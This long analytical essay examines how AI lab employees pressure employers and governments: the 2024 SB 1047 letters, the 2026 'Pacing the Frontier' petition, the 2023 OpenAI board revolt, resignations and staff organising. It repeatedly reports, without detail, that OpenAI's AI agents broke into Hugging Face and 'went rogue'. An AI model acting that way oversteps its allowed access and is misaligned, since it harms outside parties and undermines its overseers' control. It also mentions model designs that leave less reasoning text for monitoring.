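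Employees lose most of their leverage when they appeal to a government instead of their employer, because the departure of 40 leading researchers would hurt OpenAI but hardly affect a governor. They have to rely on their expertise and on publicity. Readers of Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post about the 2026 petition, disagreed about how effective these are. One wrote that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and that physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little political influence despite having built them. Another, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, wrote that such letters are very useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, and credible public signals give them cover to act.

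### SB 1047 and the two letters of 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 targeted developers of AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Fortune (2024), it would have required them to write safety protocols, be able to shut down a runaway model and report security incidents. It would have protected whistleblowers, created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed duties on companies that supplied the computing power. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The Markup (2024) reported that Meta told lawmakers the bill would deter innovation in California, and that more than 130 startup founders warned that its vague language could "kill California tech". Anthropic asked for changes and, after lawmakers amended the bill, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, supported it.

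On 22 August 2024, two former OpenAI employees wrote to the governor and legislative leaders about SB 1047. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked his shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They were disappointed but not surprised that it was lobbying against the bill. They alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They acknowledged that these incidents had not caused a catastrophe, but argued that this was only because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet.

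Their best argument was that AI developers, including OpenAI, had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly have made companies show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and held them accountable if they weren't. These commitments made it awkward for OpenAI to call the requirements unworkable, though a company can reasonably accept a promise that it interprets for itself and reject the same promise once a court can enforce it.

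Saunders and Kokotajlo also replied to the warning that developers would leave California. They wrote that OpenAI had said the same about Europe's AI Act and no exodus had followed. The bill would also have applied to any company doing business in California, so moving the head office would not have avoided it.

Current staff joined in on 9 September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number at 113. The employees' statement said that the most powerful AI models might soon pose severe risks, such as easier access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks.

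Tech.co cited a San Francisco Standard report that 37 of the signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Roughly a third of the signers were therefore openly contradicting their current employer, and others may have been doing so anonymously. Many signers were not contradicting an employer, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had already left Google, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which thought the bill was probably worth having.

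No current OpenAI employee signed the right-to-warn letter by name in June. Three months later, 15 signed a statement supporting SB 1047, apparently by name. By then OpenAI had dropped its threat to cancel vested shares. The new statement accused no company and had far more signers, so each one stood out less. Any of these differences could have lowered employees' participation thresholds, but we can't tell from the two letters which mattered most.

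### The case against the bill, and the veto

People could oppose SB 1047 and still believe that AI posed risks. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that regulation to promote AI safety was critical, but that SB 1047 demanded unrealistic guarantees and exposed companies to liability whether or not they were at fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that some of the bill's mandates went further than Europe's AI Act.

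The bill's critics included Democrats who favoured regulating AI as well as business groups with an interest in lighter rules. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, all members of Congress from California, had urged a veto. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still saw substantial problems with how the bill was constructed.

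The objection about liability deserves the most weight. Even a developer that takes every reasonable precaution may be unable to guarantee that nobody will misuse its model. The employees who signed knew a lot about what AI models could do, but they had no special knowledge of how courts would apply a new legal duty or whether investors would go elsewhere. The objection about federal duplication looks weaker now, since Congress had not passed even the AI whistleblower bill by early November 2026.

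Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

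These objections are in some tension, since covering dangerous small models would require a broader bill and sparing harmless uses would require a narrower one. Newsom argued that regulation should depend on a system's actual risks, whatever it cost to train. He offered no alternative test, though he promised to work with the legislature on one.

Newsom did not mention the employees, but he agreed with much of what they had said. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. The employees had called the most powerful models dangerous, and he accepted that they might be. But he rejected a law that singled out the largest models, and the employees' only argument for that approach was that testing those models was feasible.

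### Whether the 2024 letters left a trace

The letters failed to achieve their immediate aim. Any wider effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign, which included Musk, prominent academics and Hollywood actors. The employees might have influenced Newsom's remarks about the danger, but he could have taken the same view from Hinton or his own advisers.

SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and California passed a year later, is a better place to look for employee influence. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a requirement to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, a public computing cluster for research, and whistleblower protections. The 2024 signers would have recognised the whistleblower protections, but SB 1047 already contained such protections before current staff spoke up in September. If employees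 influenced that part of SB 53, they more likely did so through the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter.

Opponents had a clearer effect. The Assembly analysis says that lawmakers changed SB 53 to address their concerns, and the law does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says that New York's RAISE Act built on SB 53 and that in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety auditors. A generous account would credit the 2024 signers with a small part in all three laws, because they probably made it harder for companies to tell legislators that only outsiders worried about catastrophic risks. But nobody has published evidence from a legislator's or the governor's office that the letter changed a vote or a clause.

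### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

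The statement's one request was for Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause.

They did not say what the tools should be. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signers, wanted to start with more openness in the United States about training runs and safeguards, and then build a system of international coordination that governments could verify. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, noted that the statement did not describe particular interventions or give evidence that would convince lawmakers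 of the danger.

The vague wording helped recruit signers with very different views. Zvi pointed to three choices: the signers asked to prepare for an intervention without calling for one now, wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

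Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the signers had given up too much for this breadth. He welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling", and wanted it to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Zvi agreed that society might need that option but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers. Both may be right, since a milder text attracts more names but makes each signature weaker evidence of what the person would support if a slowdown began to cost their employer money.

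### How many signed, and how anyone knows

The organisers, who had help from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gathered most of the names before publishing any. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers at launch. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a total of 1,324 a few days later, so about 86% had signed by the day of publication. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, explained his signature partly in Chwe's terms, saying the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

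GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on launch day. It then had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, who made up nearly a quarter of the total. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, with a handful from smaller companies. The list began with chief scientists and other executives, but it also included recruiters, sales staff and a content producer. Later signers included DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs another AI company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

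Readers can check many of the named signers themselves, but they have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones, whom the site identifies only by employer. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" joked that he had signed with his real name and the organisers decided it would be cooler to list him as roon. They evidently knew who he was, but one case doesn't show how carefully they checked everyone else.

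It is unclear why 267 people wanted anonymity for a mild request that Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Some may have feared online abuse or worried about what a future employer would think. Others may have worked for a company that had not taken a position, or doubted that their own company's approval would last.

### How companies and legislators responded

Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research on AI systems that build their successors had pointed to the same need. OpenAI said the world might at some point have to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, Hadas Gold of CNN reported.

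Sam Altman did not sign, but he was in Washington that week and told reporters that he agreed with many of the principles, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Two years earlier, his company had opposed a state bill that would not have directly slowed development. The TechCrunch reporter Rebecca Bellan told CBS News that OpenAI had not slowed its own pace, and she suspected that competition mattered more to the company than its executives' worries. Altman had by then said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause some training, which counts against her first point, though pausing after an accident is different from accepting a limit in advance.

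On 3 September, five state legislators, including sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws, called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they proposed that the companies negotiate the framework together and let third parties verify it. They still wanted legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

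In July, employees had asked a government to act because no company could slow down alone. By September, legislators thought governments would probably be too slow and were asking the companies to act instead. Schulman had already said he wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Later that month Altman accepted part of the argument, saying companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

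### Dissent and endorsement

The 2024 and 2026 letters give very different evidence about employees' power over their employers, although staff of competing companies signed both and addressed both to a government. Dissent contradicts the employer's position, while endorsement supports a position the employer already holds or readily adopts, so the same letter can be dissent at one company and endorsement at another.

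| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Current staff known to have signed in September 2024 | Response to Pacing the Frontier | Signers at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 | Endorsed the text | 330 |
| Google | Opposed | 19, all at DeepMind | No immediate reply | 191 |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 | Declined to comment | 62 |
| Anthropic | Probably beneficial once amended | At least one, Olah | Endorsed the text; chief executive signed | 533 |

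In 2024, at least 37 employees asked California's governor to sign SB 1047 while their employers were lobbying him to veto it. In 2026, none of the four companies publicly opposed what Pacing the Frontier asked for, so its signers were not contradicting any position their employers had stated. Almost half of them worked for Anthropic, which on 4 June, more than seven weeks before the petition, had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Google and Meta said nothing at the time, so their employees who signed were neither opposing nor endorsing a company position.

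The petition would have had more than a thousand signers without its executives, so it is collective action on any ordinary definition, though some people might call it lobbying because chief scientists and a chief executive signed it. We can learn little from the executives' support about how many employees it takes to make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

Staff may have moved the executives, most plausibly at OpenAI. The company had opposed SB 1047, and by July 2026 hundreds of its employees wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown. Its chief scientist and chief research officer signed the petition, and both depend on retaining the researchers who also signed. Altman called the petition "very important", according to a reporter's notes in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. If so, employees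 may have written a position that the company then adopted.

Accounts of that remark differ, however. Axios reported in its article about the prisoner's dilemma that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, and the same claim appears in the reporter's notes. A company that edits a petition before its staff sign it is making sure that it finds the text acceptable. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, dismisses the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the whole letter as a conspiracy theory and credits Guidelight and Encode. Both accounts could be true, since nonprofits could have organised the letter and still let companies negotiate the wording.

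The Hugging Face breach, rather than staff pressure, may explain OpenAI's shift. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Semafor described the company as changing course after its agents went rogue. The breach probably also persuaded many employees to sign, in which case staff and executives were responding to the same event. The organisers may know who signed when. If hundreds of researchers signed before any executive did, the case for staff influence would be stronger, though the executives could still have reached the same view independently.

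There is also a strong case that the executives had little to lose by agreeing to the request. Nobody asked them to delay a model or accept a limit on their own company, and the government would do most of the work. An international rule would also bind their rivals, and a company that was ahead might even gain if everyone slowed down together. By endorsing the text, an employer could also direct its staff's worries towards Washington. If C is close to zero, a company will agree under almost any pressure, or none, so we can't infer from its agreement how much pressure staff applied.

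The petition may have affected the signers more than their employers. They learned how many colleagues shared at least some of their concern, which could make a later, riskier act feel less lonely. The launch-day signers include Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, and Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch of Google. By the end of October, OpenAI had fired Wang and the other three had resigned. Coxon publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices less than two months after he and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition.

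## Threatening to leave: OpenAI in November 2023 and the resignations of 2026

When AI researchers resign, their employer may lose a great deal, but a governor loses nothing. The leverage staff gain by threatening to leave depends on who can afford to go, where they would work next and how hard they would be to replace. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, and the board gave way the next day. In September 2026, one researcher publicly left Anthropic, and within a week the heads of several AI companies had endorsed slower development.

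### Who can leave, and where to

Unvested shares and work visas keep many employees from resigning on principle. A new employer can remove most of these obstacles by matching their pay, replacing the shares and sponsoring visas, so a threat to resign is most credible when another company has already offered them jobs.

The company's loss depends on how many people leave at once and who they are. A team can cover for one missing colleague for months, but if the whole team leaves, the remaining staff may not know how to run the training code, and a competitor may have hired the people who do.

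A job offer from a rival company can make a threat to leave credible, but it can also make the threat useless as a protest. Researchers who think their company behaves badly can move to a better one, but those who object to the race between companies gain little by joining a rival, because the same work continues there.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to the company's mission rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned in protest. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. On Sunday night, after talks about Altman's return had failed, they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest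 backer, then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, with jobs for any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

Some staff stayed up all night arguing about what to do, and dozens posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." On Monday they sent the board a letter, which Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* printed in full. They accused the directors of undermining the company and of never giving written evidence for their allegations against Altman. They wanted the directors to appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. That wording left each of them free to stay, although a few lines later they promised to take this step "imminently".

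The share of OpenAI's staff who had signed the letter rose from about two-thirds to nearly all in less than a day. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) put the first tally at about 500. The journalist Kara Swisher posted 505 "of 700 employees", or 72%, but most later reports gave OpenAI about 770 staff, which makes the share 66%. The total had passed 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and Wired counted 738 by 5:10 pm in New York. By the end of Monday it was 747, or 97%, according to a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave a figure of at least 725 on Tuesday, probably from an earlier tally.

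The first people to sign included Murati, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier. Staff had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides. He posted that he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

The remaining three directors were at first willing to find out whether staff would really leave. Meanwhile, investors were exploring legal action against the directors, and rivals were recruiting OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the full pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that he extended the offer to staff whose US visas were at risk.

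On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman returned as chief executive and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. Adam D'Angelo, one of the old directors, stayed, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat on the board. Altman also agreed to an inquiry into his conduct.

### What 97% of staff proved

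Microsoft had promised to match OpenAI employees' pay, so leaving would have cost them little, but the promise was only verbal and some staff doubted that Microsoft would keep it. OpenAI salaries typically started at $300,000, with share packages worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI. Matching that for all 770 people would have cost Microsoft more than $600 million a year. Most employees did not want to work at Microsoft anyway. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Both accounts draw on the same Business Insider article, so they count as one source, but it is believable because the people it quoted were admitting to something unflattering.

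Staff also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It put the deal on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman came back, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

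With stakes this large, each person who joins a threat to leave can give others more reason to join. In an invented example, an employee's shares are worth $2 million if everybody stays, and lose value in proportion to the number of colleagues who leave. She thinks there is an even chance that Microsoft will keep its promise to replace them, so the offer is worth $1 million to her, and she does better by leaving once more than half of the staff have gone. A more sceptical colleague, who puts the chance at one in four, does better by leaving once more than three-quarters have gone. Without an outside offer, both would do better financially by staying, however many people left. This is why a paid exit can draw in people who have no strong opinion about the dispute. Researchers who quit over safety cannot expect the same effect, because no company is offering to hire everyone who agrees with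 them.

Some people signed under pressure, Wccftech reported from the same Business Insider article. By Monday night only about 23 employees had not signed, few enough for anyone to list them. Toner said in May 2024 that many staff had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, though she had reason to think so, as one of the directors the revolt removed. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, says he refused to sign. Nothing shows that his refusal led to his dismissal. The pressure to conform makes the last 200 signatures weaker evidence of what people wanted than the first 500.

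The signers were also defending their chief executive, alongside most of the other executives, the investors and the company's most important partner, against a board of four people, one of whom changed sides. Nobody knows whether the board would have given way to 500 signatures, or to the investors alone. We therefore can't infer from the letter how many employees it would take to make a chief executive with those allies back down.

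It is also unclear whether the directors feared losing the company. The staff claimed in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the directors meant this, they would not have feared OpenAI's collapse in itself, but they might have feared that its researchers would continue the same work at Microsoft, where a nonprofit board would have no say over it. By holding out, the directors would have lost control of the technology they were supposed to supervise. This is an inference, since they did not explain their decision in these terms, but it fits how quickly they settled.

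The change lasted, and Altman still ran the company in 2026. Ten days after the dismissal, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* observed that, on the surface, almost the same team was back at work. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the inquiry concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The inquiry was the other side's main gain from the settlement, but it produced no written report. Many current and former employees told the New Yorker that this shocked them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

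### One resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had none of these supports when he left Anthropic. He was 27, British and trained as a mathematician. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in a thread on X. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quoted the thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

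The rest of his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried in Turkish, explained why people keep building a technology they fear. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic understood it well, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought this was an arrogant bet for a private company to make on everyone's behalf. He was more hopeful about agreements between American labs to slow down, and thought that avoiding a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

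Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he told The Wall Street Journal that he had found its efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report of the interview.

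In messages to colleagues obtained by The New York Times, one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and another wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the same day and said the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. On Friday, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

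These people spoke under their own names while they still had jobs. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said that researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". His description matches Kuran's account of how hidden opinion becomes public. The group chats are unusually good evidence for it because they show that colleagues agreed with Coxon before he spoke publicly.

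Executives responded within days. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies had to advance their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed.

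Most of this was talk. Altman's offer depended on what his rivals did, and a company can wait indefinitely for others to go first without breaking a conditional promise. The exception was a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived, what they can see and whether they may publish it, but have no similar way to check a stated willingness to slow down.

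Critics doubted the executives from the start. The digital rights group Fight for the Future published *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) two days after the essay appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, and a reputation for prudence could help them with investors and regulators.

By December the commitments had produced little that staff could rely on. In November, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that employees organise to hold the companies to their September promises. For example, they could demand that the companies hire independent evaluators, with the same access as employees, by a fixed date. His example implies that the companies had neither hired the evaluators nor set a firm deadline. In late November, researchers and executives at the leading companies still disagreed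 about whether to keep developing the most advanced models at all, according to Mint's summary of Axios reporting, so the companies had probably not agreed to a slowdown.

### How much the July incidents explain

Coxon's resignation may not have caused all of this. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss it, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reported that Amodei and more than a thousand AI company workers had signed Pacing the Frontier six weeks before Coxon left. On this view, executives were already moving toward a slowdown and Coxon resigned at the right moment.

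Coxon partly agreed. He wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs easier to reach, and he told an interviewer that such incidents had increased his alarm until "eventually it kind of snapped". If so, the incidents helped cause both the resignation and the executives' response to it.

Two quieter departures, both before the July disclosure, support the same explanation. A safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to take up poetry, warning that the world was in danger, and no executive is known to have promised anything in response. Coxon's own move from OpenAI to Anthropic was also partly about safety, and it drew no public notice. The comparison is rough, because Coxon worked on making models more capable rather than on safety, and he left the first time for a rival and the second time with a public denunciation.

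But the incidents cannot easily account for the timing. If the shock in July had been enough, companies could have promised to admit outside evaluators in July or August. Instead, they supported a petition asking the government to act, and Anthropic's commitment came four days after Coxon's posts. A 3,800-word essay could have been in preparation for weeks, though, and other things had happened since July. On 3 September, state legislators had asked the companies to negotiate a slowdown, and in the week before the resignation OpenAI had told reporters that its newest model amounted to artificial general intelligence.

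The incidents probably made executives willing to talk about slowing down, and Coxon probably affected when they did so and how much they said. He was a negligible share of Anthropic's staff, but he had influence because of what he knew and because colleagues said publicly that he was right. It also helped that his employer had built its reputation on the concern he was raising.

### Scott Alexander's case for organising

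In Astral Codex Ten's November post, Alexander responded to people who had concluded that they should quit too. He advised them to stay and organise, in a union or something like one, and based his case on four claims about what AI researchers can do.

He first argues that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. They therefore don't depend on the law the way Starbucks workers do, since Starbucks could replace a whole shop. A company would hesitate to fire dozens of researchers even if the law allowed it, and the news coverage would be terrible.

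The scarcity of researchers protects a group of them better than it protects the individuals who have to start the group. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, got plenty of bad press, and survived. Labs can also replace researchers by hiring from one another. A lab that lost 20 people to a protest could try to replace them by offering higher pay, which would hurt the lab but would also move talent towards the employers who cared least about the protest. Because researchers are scarce across the whole industry, staff can take full advantage of that scarcity only if people at rival companies refuse to fill the vacancies.

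Alexander also claims that very few people are needed. If a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, he writes, the company will want to negotiate whether or not the law requires it. He is probably right that the company would negotiate, since a meeting takes only an afternoon of management's time.

Getting what they ask for is harder. In the hypothetical lab, where each leading researcher's departure costs $20 million, the certain loss of a dozen would cost $240 million. Adding $150 million of outside damage brings the total to $390 million, still less than the $500 million cost of conceding. The same dozen could win a cheaper demand, such as written rules on when staff may talk to outside safety groups. Alexander notes that even a union with full legal recognition can only make an employer bargain in good faith, not agree. He gives no example of a dozen researchers winning a safety demand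 in this way.

Alexander's most original claim is that workers could reach agreements that their executives can't, because negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order researchers to adopt a looped transformer, a design that repeats its internal calculations and leaves people with less text they can read to monitor the model. The researchers refuse, and Altman answers that Anthropic will build it first. OpenAI's staff then ask the employees' union at Anthropic whether its members would strike if their company built it. If they would, neither company has to worry that the other will build it first.

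In the two-lab race with invented scores, each lab gained one point by racing, whatever its rival did. In theory, a strike that took more than one point from a racing lab would make going slowly the better choice, just as a government fine would. But only labs with organised staff would face a strike. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped model, and hopes that an agreement between two unions would become a standard for the rest of the industry or a starting point for governments.

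The legal position is weaker than Alexander's example suggests. In 1941 the US Supreme Court held that unions are exempt from antitrust law when they act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups. Four years later it ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep outside equipment out of the city. If Altman and Amodei privately welcomed their staffs' pact, a court might treat it as an agreement between the companies, made through the unions. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal, especially if it looked like a "nod-and-wink" deal or concerned a purely political demand. He would still like to see it tried, because he expects advanced AI to arrive before the courts finish and any penalties to be weak, but employees who had to pay for a lawyer in the meantime might disagree.

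Making the telephone call would also reveal an unreleased design to a competitor's staff. OpenAI had just dismissed three people after accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and a leak to a rival lab would be much worse. Staff could avoid this by agreeing in advance on general rules, for instance that neither group will work on models whose reasoning people cannot monitor, but they would then need a way to check that the other side was keeping to them.

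Executives may not need the help, either. Altman said in September that companies did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting together. If he is right, antitrust law is partly an excuse, and a workers' agreement would be useful mainly for removing that excuse.

Finally, Alexander warns that AI systems that improve themselves could begin to make AI researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, so these employees may never have as much leverage again. He also thinks job loss is the best issue for recruiting colleagues, since those who are not worried about human extinction may still worry about their jobs. Job loss is also plainly a working condition, which matters for the legal protection of a strike.

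But if automation is that close, managers know it too. They can agree to talk, promise something vague and wait for the researchers' bargaining power to disappear. Any concession the staff had won would then have to last without their pressure, and Google's pledge on AI weapons did not survive 2025. Staff would therefore do better to ask for things that other people can enforce, such as contracts with outside evaluators or a new law, than for promises from management. If automation is slower than Alexander expects, hurrying is a mistake, and recruiting over several years would build something stronger than a dozen famous names. Staff can't know which is the case, but being wrong about the date would hurt them less if they organised early than if they waited.

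Alexander also has an argument for people who trust their employers. Executives who want to make a believable promise about safety have nobody inside the company to enforce it. A staff organisation that threatened to investigate and make a fuss if they broke their word would make the promise more credible to outsiders. This argument seems sound, and it would give a well-meaning chief executive a reason to welcome such a group, but it depends on the group being willing to embarrass people its members admire.

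### Quitting or staying

Alexander wrote that the latest argument among safety-minded employees had not settled whether to quit or stay. Coxon himself had allowed for either choice. He accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race, and he ended his thread by asking researchers who remained whether they would keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Quitting in protest is easier to justify for people in pretraining than for people in alignment, though alignment researchers probably think about it most. Coxon trained models to be more capable, so by leaving he stopped doing the work he objected to. When a safety researcher leaves, the company keeps building the same models with one fewer person trying to make them safe.

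A public resignation can be used only once. It frees a person to speak, gets attention and proves sincerity, but afterwards that person can put pressure on the company only through further interviews. Someone who stays can keep raising problems, with up-to-date knowledge of what the company is doing. In September Hubinger said publicly, while still in his post, that Coxon was right and that his own employer had no plan. Whether staff can do this depends on the employer, and OpenAI's dismissals the following month made staying look less safe there.

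The two choices also depend on each other. Coxon's posts might have been dismissed as one unhappy man's opinion if people still at Anthropic and its rivals had not confirmed them. Those people had been saying the same things in private chats for months, but they did not say them publicly until Coxon, who no longer feared for his job, had done so.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation. She wrote that workers might be wondering whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The group wants stronger safeguards and hopes to help staff collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". By November it was supporting employees who wanted to organise and looking into different models for doing so. It has not publicly reported any successes. Because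 it works across several companies, it may find it easier to share advice than to direct a strike at one of them.

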